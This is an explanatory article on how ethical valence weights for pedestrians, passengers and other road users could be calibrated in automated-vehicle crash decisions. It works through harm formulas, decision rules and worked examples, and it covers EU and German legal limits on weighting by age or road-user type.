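# Calibrating Ethical Weights for Road Users in Automated Vehicle Decisions

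## What valence weights are and why they need calibrating

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Most of the time, it can keep everyone around it safe. Occasionally, the software may predict that every available action will end in a collision. Researchers call this a dilemma situation, in which the vehicle has to distribute harm between people. Valence weights are numbers that set how much each person's expected harm counts in that choice. Calibrating them means finding numbers that make the vehicle act as people have agreed it should in a set of test situations.

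In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) describe a car carrying passengers down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It can only swerve left into another car, go straight into a pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. In their model, hitting the wall hurts only the passengers, hitting the pedestrian hurts only the pedestrian, and hitting the other car hurts people in both vehicles. The simplest harm-minimising vehicle estimates how badly each action would hurt each person, adds up the estimates for each action, and takes the action with the smallest total.

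Adding up harms without weighting them already involves a moral judgement, because it treats harm to a passenger as exactly as bad as the same amount of harm to a pedestrian. Many people would disagree with that. Some would say the pedestrian should count for more because pedestrians get nothing out of the ride, while a passenger who owns or has hired the car may expect it to favour her. Valence weights make explicit how much harm to each road user counts, so somebody has to choose the values.

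### The Ethical Valence Theory

The idea comes from AVEthics, a French project that brought together philosophers, roboticists and psychologists. The project summary on the French National Research Agency's site, *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* (Dogan, 2016), lists a September 2016 start, a 36-month term and a grant of 149,825 euros. In the project's opening paper, *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues suggest an early form of the weights, a numerical value for each entity in traffic that the vehicle's control algorithms would take into account. They add a special "self" value for the vehicle because the people inside may not share an ethics of self-sacrifice. They took the word "valence" from a 1938 analysis of driving by J. J. Gibson and L. E. Crooks, where it means roughly the hazard weight of a possible action.

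By 2020 this had grown into the Ethical Valence Theory, which starts from the premise that everyone near the vehicle has a moral claim not to be harmed by it. The worse the injury a person stands to suffer, the stronger the claim. No single claim settles the decision, because other people's claims can conflict with it. A valence is the priority given to a claim because of the class its holder belongs to, separate from the size of the harm. (Moral philosophers usually use the word for whether a reason counts for or against an act.) A moral profile is the decision rule that combines claims and valences to determine when the vehicle favours its passengers and when it favours others.

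Evans and colleagues separate claim from valence, though both raise or lower a person's priority, because they had two conflicting worries. People may refuse to use vehicles that ignore public expectations, and the safety gains would then be lost. But vehicles that simply copy public opinion would also copy its prejudices. The claim therefore represents what is morally required, worked out from facts about injury, and the valence represents what a society finds acceptable.

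Age shows why harm and valence should be kept separate. An old pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die from a given impact, which is a fact about harm and strengthens the pedestrian's claim. Some societies give the old special standing, while others would rather spare the young. These are facts about opinion and belong in the valence. If an engineer feeds age into one combined score, no one can tell whether it stands for harm or opinion, so a critic can't reject the use of opinion while keeping the adjustment for harm.

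### From a crash to a number

To compare claims the vehicle needs a measure of harm. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, reason that harm should grow with the impulse a person receives in the crash and with that person's physical vulnerability, and they reduce this to a product:

harm = vulnerability constant × change of velocity in the crash

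Crash researchers have used change of velocity as their main measure of severity for decades. The model's calculation depends on what the vehicle hits. In the model, a car that hits a pedestrian does not slow down, because it is so much heavier, and the pedestrian takes on its speed. A car that hits a wall stops. Two cars that collide are assumed to stick together and conserve momentum, so the lighter car undergoes the larger change. In the simulation by de Moura and colleagues, the automated car weighs 2,185 kg with its load and the other car 1,145 kg, so in any crash between them the people in the smaller car undergo 1.9 times the change of velocity that people in the automated car do.

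The vulnerability constant makes the same change of velocity count for more when the person is less protected. In their 2020 article Evans and colleagues calculate it as

vulnerability constant = 1 ÷ (1 − *P*)

where *P* is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury at that change of velocity. The letters refer to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors score each injury by severity up to a maximum of 6. MAIS is the highest score among a person's injuries, and MAIS3+ means a highest score of 3 or more, so at least one serious injury. The European Union uses it as its standard measure of serious injury on the road. If *P* is zero the constant is 1, and harm equals the change of velocity in metres per second. If *P* is one half, the constant is 2 and harm doubles.

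Because an action can have more than one result, the last step is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm in each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For the pedestrian in the street, the published harm is 15.71. A car that holds straight on has a probability of 0.8 of staying on that path and hitting the pedestrian. It has a probability of 0.1 each way of drifting onto a neighbouring path and hitting the other car or the wall, which leaves the pedestrian unhurt. The pedestrian's expected harm is therefore 0.8 × 15.71 = 12.57. The 0.8 is assumed for this example, not measured from real vehicles. The model also assumes that the vehicle has everyone's exact position.

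Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the injury data are poor. Open crash databases do not record impact velocities and seldom give the vehicle type or the direction of impact, so the article uses a simple linear relation. Its thresholds for car crashes come from American data on belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 in crashes without rollover, which excludes every child in a back seat. Pedestrian injury depends a good deal on age, but the risk curves do not account for the ages of the people in the sample. The underlying studies cover few countries, rely on estimated collision speeds, ignore the vehicle's mass and shape, and score injuries by different methods. A vehicle on the road would also lack information about how its passengers were sitting and how structurally sound the other car was.

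Working backwards from the pedestrian's harm of 15.71 shows how much this matters. Dividing it by the change of velocity in that collision, 14.1 metres per second, gives a vulnerability constant of about 1.11, which the formula returns when the probability of serious injury is 10 per cent. That probability looks far too low, because the same article sets the threshold for severe injury to a pedestrian at 6.94 metres per second, and this pedestrian undergoes about twice that change. The passengers who hit the wall undergo a change of 14.2 metres per second and a harm of 15.80, which also gives a constant of about 1.11. The worked example therefore treats a pedestrian and a car passenger as equally fragile, although the constant was introduced to reflect differences in vulnerability.

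*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), the book chapter that proposes calibration, lists relative vulnerability among the things a valence may express, along with fairness and liability. Harm figures like those above leave out a pedestrian's fragility, so anyone who wants the vehicle to take it into account has to include it in the weight. If better crash data later raise the pedestrian's harm figure and the weight stays the same, the fragility is counted twice. A set of weights is therefore valid only with the harm model used to calibrate it, and it needs recalibrating when better data change that model.

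The linear scale causes a different problem. On this scale, fifteen people who each undergo a velocity change of 1 metre per second suffer about as much total harm as one person who undergoes a change of 15, although the fifteen would probably not be seriously hurt. A class weight cannot correct this because it multiplies small and large harms by the same factor.

### The weighted sum and its ratios

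In their first version de Moura and colleagues had the vehicle take the action with the smallest plain sum of expected harms, one of three decision rules they tried. The 2023 chapter puts a weight in front of each term:

chosen action = the action *a* with the smallest value of *w*₁*h*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ(*a*)

Here *h*₁(*a*) is the expected harm to the first road user if the vehicle takes action *a*, and *w*₁ is that road user's valence weight. If pedestrians have a weight of 2 and passengers a weight of 1, one unit of harm to a pedestrian counts as much as two units of harm to a passenger.

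Only the ratios between weights affect the choice. Replacing weights of 2 and 1 with 200 and 100 multiplies every total by 100, so the same option still has the smallest total. The weight for one class can therefore be fixed at 1, which leaves two weights to find when there are three classes. Leaving weights out of the formula is equivalent to setting every ratio to 1, which is a moral position that needs defending like any other.

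The 2020 version of the theory could not supply these numbers because its valences were ranks. One example hierarchy ran from A for a young pedestrian down to F for an adult in a vehicle, and the two moral profiles in that article used only the order. Adding up weighted harms also requires knowing how much higher one rank is than another. Figures from the simulation by de Moura and colleagues show how much the ranks leave undecided. In the simulation, two pedestrians step into the road, the automated car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and another car appears right in front of it. The table gives the published expected harms for two of the braking actions and their weighted totals for three pedestrian weights, with everyone in a car weighted at 1.

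| Action | Harm in automated car | Harm to pedestrian | Harm in other car | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and head for the pedestrian | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 8.86 | 10.81 |
| Brake and head for the other car | 3.55 | 0 | 6.81 | 10.36 | 10.36 | 10.36 |

The car hits the pedestrian at a weight of 1 or 2 and hits the other car at 2.5. The switch comes at about 2.4, and none of the other three braking actions listed for this rule does better at any of these weights. Both 2 and 2.5 are consistent with ranking pedestrians above car occupants, so a society that has settled on that ranking still hasn't determined whom the car hits. The simulation also treats each vehicle as a single road user, however many people are in it, so a weight might end up implicitly accounting for the number of occupants too.

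The table can also be used to infer a weight from a judgment. Given these harm figures, anyone who thinks the car should spare the pedestrian here is committed to a weight above roughly 2.4. Calibration relies on repeating this inference over many situations.

### The proposal of 2023

Evans and colleagues discuss calibration in one sentence, directly below the weighted sum. They write that using valences as weights raises the question of how to calibrate them, and suggest that one might define "a set of standard use cases and the respective desired results" and then look for "the range of values for these weights that produce the best acceptable results". They give no worked example, and they do not specify how many use cases there should be, who states the desired results, or what to do if no weights produce all of those results. The aim is also a little unclear, since "range" suggests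 finding every set of weights that passes, while "best" suggests finding a single set.

It is more useful to read the word "range" literally. A standard use case is then a benchmark scenario, meaning a traffic situation with specified positions, speeds and probabilities. Its desired result is the desired outcome, the action that the people setting the weights say the vehicle should take. The feasible range is the set of all weights that give the desired outcome in every benchmark scenario, and it may be wide, narrow or empty.

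An earlier passage of the chapter discusses fitting a related weight, which applies in ordinary driving. The vehicle's planner scores each possible move and deducts points for closing in on another road user. Evans and colleagues multiply that deduction by a weight expressing how the other person's valence compares with that of the passengers. A larger weight makes the car slow down or leave more room. They would first fit the weight function on "specially selected dilemma situations", then fit the parameters unrelated to ethics, such as those for lane-keeping and arrival time. This order is meant to keep the later fitting from cancelling out the effect of the ethical weights. Official standards might specify which types of collision, in which road environments, the fitting should allow, forbid or consider at all.

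According to a footnote to that passage, the ethical valence is not a parameter to fit and must come from societal and acceptability concerns, so that it reflects a population's "common sense" about dilemmas. Taken literally, this conflicts with a plan to find the weights by calculation. The two are compatible if society sets the order of the classes and the verdicts on the scenarios, and calculation is used only to find numbers that agree with both.

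No published work up to December 2026 appears to have carried out the procedure. The closest is a study of everyday driving by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, which simulates an automated car behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where the markings forbid overtaking. They score four trajectories from the standpoints of a policymaker who cares about the rules, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who cares about safety and comfort. With equal weights on the three, overtaking with the smallest gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, which most people would hardly expect from equal weights. Suryana and colleagues also map which trajectory scores highest for each mix of weights. Choosing a desired outcome and using the map to find the weights that produce it would be calibration on a single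 scenario. But they choose and vary the weights by hand, and the weights apply to standpoints on the manoeuvre rather than to injuries in a crash. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) instead learns a driving reward from human preferences. Its default weights of 0.3 and 0.7 balance a safety term against the learned term, so they don't set how much pedestrians count relative to passengers.

Part of the reason may be that the field has moved on. In the talk *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, Evans (2025), the theory's first author, assigns work on crash dilemmas and public acceptability to an "old school" of 2014 to 2020. She urges her audience to stop talking about the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway tram should kill. She also reports the engineers' reply that robust design should prevent such crashes, and that if one becomes unavoidable, the remaining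 seconds are better used to brake and steer to make it less severe. That reply has some force against weights that apply only when a collision is certain, but much less against the weight in the ordinary-driving score, which would affect how much room the car leaves every time it passes a cyclist.

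## Choosing which road users may be weighted differently

Someone has to choose which classes of road user get their own weight, whether the weights apply only in crashes or also in routine driving, such as when a car passes a cyclist. Two people in the same class count equally for the same harm, whatever the calibrated weights are, so leaving out a distinction is also a decision. Each extra class adds another weight to determine from benchmark scenarios.

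### The six classes of 2020

Evans and colleagues (2020) offer a possible list that combines age with whether a person is on foot or in a vehicle.

| Rank | Age | Road user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–18 | Pedestrian |
| B | 65 and over | Pedestrian |
| C | 0–18 | Vehicle passenger |
| D | 65 and over | Vehicle passenger |
| E | 18–65 | Pedestrian |
| F | 18–65 | Vehicle passenger |

The order follows surveys in which people in Western countries preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. It ranks all the young and old above all the adults in between, and being on foot only affects rank within each of those two groups. A 17-year-old passenger therefore outranks a 40-year-old pedestrian. The list omits cyclists and motorcyclists, and it puts the automated car's passengers in the same classes as people in other cars. Someone aged exactly 18 or 65 fits two classes. These details matter little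 in an illustration, but a programmer would have to settle them.

The article gives preference to the group with more people in a high class. In its street example, the automated car carries one young and two adult passengers (C, F, F), and the other car carries one young and one old passenger (C, D). The two young passengers cancel out and an old passenger outranks an adult, so the other car ranks higher and the third person in the automated car makes no difference.

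A weighted sum can reverse that ranking. Suppose everyone in both cars would suffer the same harm. The young passengers still cancel out, leaving two adult weights on one side and one old passenger's weight on the other. If an adult counts 1 and an old passenger 1.5, the automated car now has priority by 2 to 1.5. Keeping the 2020 ranking of these two cars requires weighting harm to an old passenger more than twice as heavily as the same harm to an adult. The group rule also leaves open how many people in class B outweigh one person in class A, whereas under a weighted sum there is always some such number.

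### Road-user type or physical protection

Evans and colleagues set no firm limit on what may define a class of road users. They mention height, gender, health, income, occupation, whether a cyclist wears a helmet and whether an adult is pushing a stroller. They argue that finer classes would let the vehicle follow public opinion more closely, but they expect most criteria to stay controversial. They read Germany's ethics rules as allowing only circumstantial classes such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". To meet such strict conditions, they suggest grouping road users by relative vulnerability, as traffic psychologists often do.

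Road-user type and physical protection overlap, but they produce different lists. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are three types of road user, but a list based on protection might group them together because none of them has a vehicle body around them. A class based on protection exists because its members are easier to hurt, which the harm estimate is supposed to measure, while a class based on type can rest on facts that injury figures don't include. For example, pedestrians get no benefit from the automated car's journey and endanger hardly anyone else, and both would still be true if they were as hard to injure as people in cars.

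### What laws and official codes forbid

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), fourteen experts appointed by the transport minister, wrote twenty rules for automated vehicles. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in unavoidable accidents. It names age, gender and physical or mental constitution but does not mention road-user type. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule.

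The Commission defends that allowance by comparing it to vaccination. A compulsory vaccine harms a few people, but everyone has reason to accept it beforehand because it lowers everyone's risk and nobody knows who will be harmed. Programming that minimises injuries could be acceptable for the same reasons if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Unequal weights do not obviously meet this condition, since giving pedestrians more weight moves risk from them to passengers. The Commission did not agree on what a vehicle should do when several lives are already in imminent danger, and asked for further study.

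The Commission says a car's user has no duty to sacrifice their life for others, which counts against a pedestrian weight high enough to send the car into a wall. But it also says that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which counts against a high weight for passengers. It does not define "involved". A person on the pavement surely isn't, but a person crossing the road might be. No weight can guarantee that uninvolved people are never sacrificed, because enough harm on the other side will always outweigh it. Guaranteeing that requires removing certain actions from the vehicle's options, such as driving onto the pavement.

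Rule 8 is a more general obstacle because, read strictly, it would rule out calibrated weights of any kind in fatal dilemmas. Under the rule, a real choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. However, the Commission's rules are only advice, and the laws that followed are narrower.

In 2021 the German parliament added provisions on driverless cars to the Road Traffic Act. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight them further by personal characteristics. This provision has no rule about passengers.

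The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles go further. Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains a nearly identical ban on weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also provides that the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to the protection of those inside, and that the strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should take road users' vulnerability into account. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, mainly to add requirements for self-parking cars, but did not change Annex II.

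The regulation does not define "personal characteristics". Being a pedestrian is probably not one, since it describes what someone is doing at the moment. The annex also calls pedestrians and cyclists "vulnerable road users", and a vehicle could hardly take their vulnerability into account if it had to ignore their type. Wheelchair users are a harder case because, although the annex lists them among the road users a vehicle must detect, giving them their own weight would mean weighting people by disability. Putting them in the same class as pedestrians avoids this problem.

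The ban on personal characteristics covers only emergencies in which life is at risk, so its wording would not stop a car from leaving extra room for a child in ordinary driving. It also does not clearly apply to a slow collision that could break someone's leg but is very unlikely to kill anyone. The Commission's rule 9, by contrast, covers every unavoidable accident.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to test their systems rigorously, submit to safety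 audits, monitor vehicles continuously and record data. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the UN regulation as number 185. The overall standard, that a vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk, limits the total danger, but many ways of dividing that danger between people could meet it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also addresses overall safety. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no rule on weighting one person against another, so any limit on such weighting would have to come from the principles or other law.

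| Text | Weights by age | Weights by road-user type | Higher weight for the car's passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 (advice) | Forbidden | No express ban | Forbidden if it sacrifices uninvolved people |
| German Road Traffic Act | Forbidden when lives are at risk | No express ban | No express rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Forbidden when lives are at risk | No express ban; vulnerability should count | Forbidden, on the natural reading |
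| UN Regulation 185 | Not settled by the general standard | Not settled by the general standard | Not settled by the general standard |
| British Act of 2024 | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |

The six-class list breaks the EU rules in two ways. It ranks people by age, and it places a young passenger in the automated car above an adult pedestrian outside it. A list based on road-user type avoids the first problem. The clause on passengers then sets a lower bound on the other weights, even before any benchmark scenarios are written. If the car's own passengers have a weight of 1, every class outside the car, including people in other cars, must have a weight of at least 1.

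### Counting fragility twice

A legally permitted class can still distort the result if its weight counts something the harm figure already includes. Under the published figures, the pedestrian in the street example is no more fragile than a car passenger. Suppose the people setting the weights correct for this by giving pedestrians a weight of 2, and better crash data later show that the pedestrian's probability of serious injury is one half. The vulnerability constant then becomes 2, and the pedestrian's harm rises from 15.71 to 2 × 14.1 = 28.2.

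This illustration uses an invented probability of one half and an invented weight of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, it also treats each action as certain to cause the intended crash, and uses the published harm of 15.80 for each of the car's three passengers if the car hits the wall.

| Where the pedestrian's fragility appears | Pedestrian's harm | Pedestrian's weight | Weighted harm, hitting the pedestrian | Weighted harm, hitting the wall |
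|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.71 | 1 | 15.71 | 47.40 |
| In the weight | 15.71 | 2 | 31.42 | 47.40 |
| In the harm figure | 28.20 | 1 | 28.20 | 47.40 |
| In both | 28.20 | 2 | 56.40 | 47.40 |

The car hits the pedestrian if only one of the corrections is made, but if both are made it hits the wall and injures three people. Some people would prefer that outcome, but here nobody chose it. It happened because the two corrections counted the pedestrian's fragility twice. If the weight of 2 stood only for fragility, it should have gone back to 1 when the harm estimate began to account for it. If part of the weight stood for something else, such as the pedestrian not benefiting from the ride, the people who set it need to have recorded how much.

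Leaving out fragility is no better, because it favours the people inside the car. A regulator checking that the vehicle does not rank people outside it below its occupants would have to examine the harm formula as well as the weights.

Age raises the same difficulty more sharply because it is relevant to both harm and valence. Evans and colleagues state in their 2023 chapter that the vulnerability constant depends only on the type of road user and the collision configuration. An 80-year-old pedestrian and a 30-year-old pedestrian therefore get the same harm figure at the same speed. If a better formula gave the younger pedestrian a probability of serious injury of 0.5 and the older one 0.6, their constants would be 2 and 2.5, and their harms at a velocity change of 14.1 metres per second would be 28.2 and 35.25.

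If local opinion favours the young and gives old pedestrians a weight of 0.8, the older person's weighted harm is 0.8 × 35.25 = 28.2, the same as the younger person's. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the car ignores age, but it estimates that the older person will be hurt more and then discounts that harm because the person is old. A society that raised the weight for old people because they are frail would count their frailty twice, since the harm estimate already includes it.

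It is unclear whether the law allows even the first adjustment. Multiplying an old person's harm by 1.25 has the same effect on the vehicle's choice whether an engineer calls the factor a vulnerability constant or a weight. The German Commission's ban on distinctions by age and physical constitution seems broad enough to cover both. The EU and German bans concern "weighting", which leaves more room to argue that they do not cover an honest injury estimate, and the EU clause on vulnerability supports that argument. Leaving age out of the harm formula is legally safer, but the formula then underestimates the injuries of old pedestrians.

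### The helmet case

An accurate harm estimate can cause problems by itself. Evans and colleagues retell an example published in 2014 by the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which an automated vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists and can tell that only one is wearing a helmet. A vehicle that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This penalises the rider for protecting himself and gives others a reason not to wear helmets. Programming the vehicle to hit the rider without a helmet avoids this, but seems to punish people for riding unprotected.

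Removing helmets from the list of classes does not stop the vehicle from choosing to hit a helmeted rider over an unhelmeted one. If the helmeted rider would suffer a harm of 12 and the other rider 20, a vehicle that weights them equally hits the helmeted rider, because the estimated harm is lower. Giving helmeted riders a higher weight changes the choice only when that weight is more than 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.67, times the other rider's. The vehicle then hits the unhelmeted rider. At exactly 20 ÷ 12 the weighted harms are equal, but any small change in the estimates would break the tie.

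Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets and give every motorcyclist the same vulnerability constant, even though helmets clearly affect the injury. The vehicle then chooses on other grounds, such as which rider it can hit at a lower speed. They also mention leaving the question to research on what the public finds acceptable, but following the survey results would still mean favouring one rider over the other.

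The incentive part of the objection is probably weak. Dilemma situations are rare, and a helmet helps in every other crash, so a rider who understood the odds would keep wearing one. The fairness part does not depend on how riders respond.

Other safety equipment raises a similar problem. If the vehicle's software had data on which of two cars had better airbags, a harm formula would favor steering into that one. Vehicle weight is different, because a heavy car protects its own occupants partly by putting people in lighter cars at greater risk. Evans and colleagues cite research that sport utility vehicles protect their passengers but are dangerous to other vehicles. A harm formula that makes heavy cars the preferred target would discourage people from buying them, which is much easier to defend than discouraging helmets.

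### What a vehicle can detect and what it may record

A class of road users is useful only if the vehicle can tell who belongs to it, often in less than a second. In 2020 Evans and colleagues wrote that object-classification algorithms could detect height, age, gender, helmets and strollers. Evans was more cautious in her 2025 talk, where she said it was an open problem which features a vehicle can detect reliably, even in normal conditions. She pointed to research in which neural networks easily misidentified familiar objects in unusual poses. People about to be hit by a car may well be in unusual poses, such as stumbling, crouching or throwing up their arms.

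Even a road user's type can be hard for an automated vehicle to identify. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

If pedestrians and cyclists have separate weights, this kind of confusion can decide who gets hurt. In the simulation described earlier, in which two pedestrians step into the road, the car's choice changes at a pedestrian weight of about 2.4. Suppose pedestrians have a weight of 2.5 and cyclists a weight of 2, and the software assigns a 70 per cent probability that the person ahead is a pedestrian and 30 per cent that she is a cyclist. The weighted average is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.35, so the car hits her. If the software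 had identified her as a pedestrian with certainty, the car would have hit the other car. Where sensors often confuse two classes and nobody has a strong reason to separate them, merging them is safer.

People inside other cars are even harder to classify, because an automated car may detect another car but not who is in its back seat. Evans and colleagues suggest that vehicles could send each other this information or that passengers could enter it themselves. For the 2020 classes, cars would have to broadcast their occupants' ages to strangers. Passengers would also have a reason to enter false ages, because someone who claimed to be 17 would move up from class F to class C.

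Evans describes the privacy problem as a gap between how much information a vehicle needs and how much it should have. The German Road Traffic Act gives some idea of what lawmakers considered necessary. It lists thirteen kinds of data that the keeper of a driverless car must store, including position, speed, acceleration, weather and software version, and requires storage after accidents and near-accidents. The list does not include the age, sex or health of people nearby. In the EU, data retrieved from a vehicle's event recorder must not identify the vehicle, its user or its owner.

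Yet anyone investigating a crash would need to know which class the vehicle assigned to each person, because the class determines the weight. Neither set of rules expressly requires a record of it. Recording that the software detected a pedestrian reveals very little about her, but recording that it classified her as over 65 or disabled would mean storing a guess about her body, made without her consent.

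### Tests for admitting a class

A proposed class should pass five tests before anyone calibrates a weight for it.

1. The law where the vehicle will drive allows the distinction. In the EU this rules out classes based on personal characteristics and any weight that places the car's own passengers above people outside.
2. There is a reason for the class apart from how badly its members would be hurt. To check, imagine two people who face exactly the same injury and ask whether one should still have priority. If the preference disappears, it belongs in the harm formula.
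3. Belonging to the class does not penalise people for protecting themselves or reward them for endangering others.
4. The vehicle can recognise members from outside, in time, and in poor light or unusual poses. The people setting the weights should also check what the vehicle does when it gets the class wrong.
5. An investigator can later learn which class the vehicle assigned without the vehicle having stored sensitive guesses about strangers.

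Weighting people by age fails the first test in the EU, and probably the fourth and fifth everywhere. Weighting them by helmet use fails the second and third. A separate class for cyclists passes the first test but is doubtful on the fourth, so it needs a good reason of its own. A class for people on foot, including wheelchair users, passes if the reason for it is that they get nothing from the automated car's journey and endanger hardly anyone. Separating the automated car's passengers from people in other cars also passes, since only its passengers chose that car and benefit from its journey, and the vehicle can always identify them.

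The reason for giving a class of road users a higher weight should be recorded with the class, because it affects who else qualifies. If pedestrians get a higher weight because the current harm formula understates their injuries, motorcyclists have a good case for the same treatment until the formula improves. But if the reason is that pedestrians pose so little danger to others, motorcyclists belong with car occupants, since a 200-kilogram machine travelling at 100 km/h is dangerous to others.

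## Choosing the decision rule that uses the weights

Given identical harm estimates, a pedestrian weight of 2 can make a car spare a pedestrian under one decision rule and hit her under another, so the weight has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes an emergency-braking system that gives a pedestrian on the road a weight of 1.0, a truck 0.75 and a car 0.5. These weights set how strongly each object features in the software's representation of the scene, and trucks outrank cars because they block more of the view. Although the numbers look like valence weights, they can't be used to decide how much injury to one person justifies sparing another.

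### Three rules that need numbers

In 2020, de Moura and colleagues tried three unweighted decision rules for dilemma situations. In a 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues added a weight to each rule.

In the weighted sum, which the chapter calls utilitarian, a weight is an exchange rate between injuries that is the same for bruises as for fractures. How the harm is distributed doesn't matter, so the car may put nearly all of it on one person to save the others. Evans and colleagues think this can look almost like targeting that person.

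The contractarian rule draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they work out to everyone's advantage, including the worst off. Evans and colleagues turn this into restrictions that a programmer could apply in order:

1. Rule out actions that break the traffic code or endanger people who had no part in the situation, such as driving onto the pavement.
2. Keep the actions in which everyone except the person facing the largest harm stays below a danger threshold.
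3. Among these, take the action *a* with the smallest value of max(*w*₁*h*₁(*a*), …, *w*ₙ*h*ₙ(*a*)), the largest weighted harm.

If no action brings the harms below the threshold, the valences determine who most needs protection. Otherwise the weight affects only who counts as worst off. The rule ignores everyone else whose harm stays below the threshold, so one person facing a high harm outweighs any number of people facing slightly lower ones.

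The restriction on breaking the traffic code is debatable. In their 2020 article, Evans and colleagues gave avoiding injury priority over traffic rules whenever the two conflict. The chapter defends the restriction on the grounds that someone hurt by an illegal manoeuvre could call it unfair and might sue. But applied strictly, the restriction would stop a car from crossing a solid line to hit an empty parked car instead of a child.

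The egalitarian rule penalises unequal harm:

chosen action = the action *a* with the smallest value of *w*₁*v*₁(*a*)*h*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*)*h*ₙ(*a*)

The chapter calls *v* a variance. The totals published in 2020 are consistent with *v* being the squared difference between one road user's expected harm and the average for all road users in the situation. On that reading, the rule multiplies each person's harm by this squared difference as well as by the weight. Someone whose harm equals the average therefore adds nothing to the total, whatever her weight. A crash that harmed everyone equally, even one that killed them all, would score zero, which is the best possible score.

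### The two pedestrians and the oncoming car

In a 2020 simulation by de Moura and colleagues, an automated car swerves around two pedestrians and meets an oncoming car. The simulation shows how much the three rules differ without weights. Everyone has a vulnerability constant of 1, because the speeds are too low for the fatality curves behind the model to separate pedestrians from car occupants. The automated car hits a pedestrian under all three rules and turns the steering at the same rate each time. Only the speed differs.

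| Rule, without weights | Chosen speed change | Harm in automated car | Harm to first pedestrian | Harm in other car | Harm to second pedestrian | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Brake | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | Keep speed | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The 2020 contractarian version had no danger threshold. It started from the action with the most equal harms and then, where possible, lowered the largest harm without raising anyone else's.

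The egalitarian result is very hard to defend. Keeping the speed constant gives expected harms of 0.385, 4.69, 0.735 and 0, which leaves all four people or groups better off than if the car accelerated. Yet the rule ranks accelerating above it, with scores of 46.05 and 50.00 (lower is better), because sparing the second pedestrian makes the harms less equal. Raising the pedestrian weight from 1 to 1.5 makes this worse, roughly doubling the margin by which hitting both pedestrians ranks above hitting one. Above a weight of about 1.8, the car switches to another of the listed actions, which mainly endangers the other car.

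De Moura and colleagues accept that the rule did worse than the other two here and suggest replacing the variance. Evans and colleagues mention using the plain difference from the average instead of its square. That would work in this case, because hitting one pedestrian would score about 16.1, the lowest of the five listed actions, and hitting both would score about 22.2. However, the rule would still give a perfect score for hurting everyone equally.

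The pedestrian weight at which the car spares the pedestrian depends on the decision rule. For the five braking actions listed for the utilitarian rule, with everyone in a car weighted at 1, minimizing the weighted sum of harms switches the choice from the pedestrian to the other car at a pedestrian weight of about 2.39. If only the largest weighted harm matters, the switch comes at 1.60, where 3.90 times the pedestrian's weight reaches 6.25, the smallest harm to the other car's occupants in any action aimed at them. Under the egalitarian formula, the switch comes at 3.49.

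| Pedestrian weight | Weighted sum | Smallest largest harm | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Other car | Pedestrian |
| 3 | Other car | Other car | Pedestrian |
| 4 | Other car | Other car | Other car |

The table shows whom the car heads for. Its third column assumes that the danger threshold makes no difference. If the threshold were 3, every action aimed at the other car would exceed it, because the automated car's own passengers would face a harm of at least 3.28. The car would then hit the pedestrian however large her weight was.

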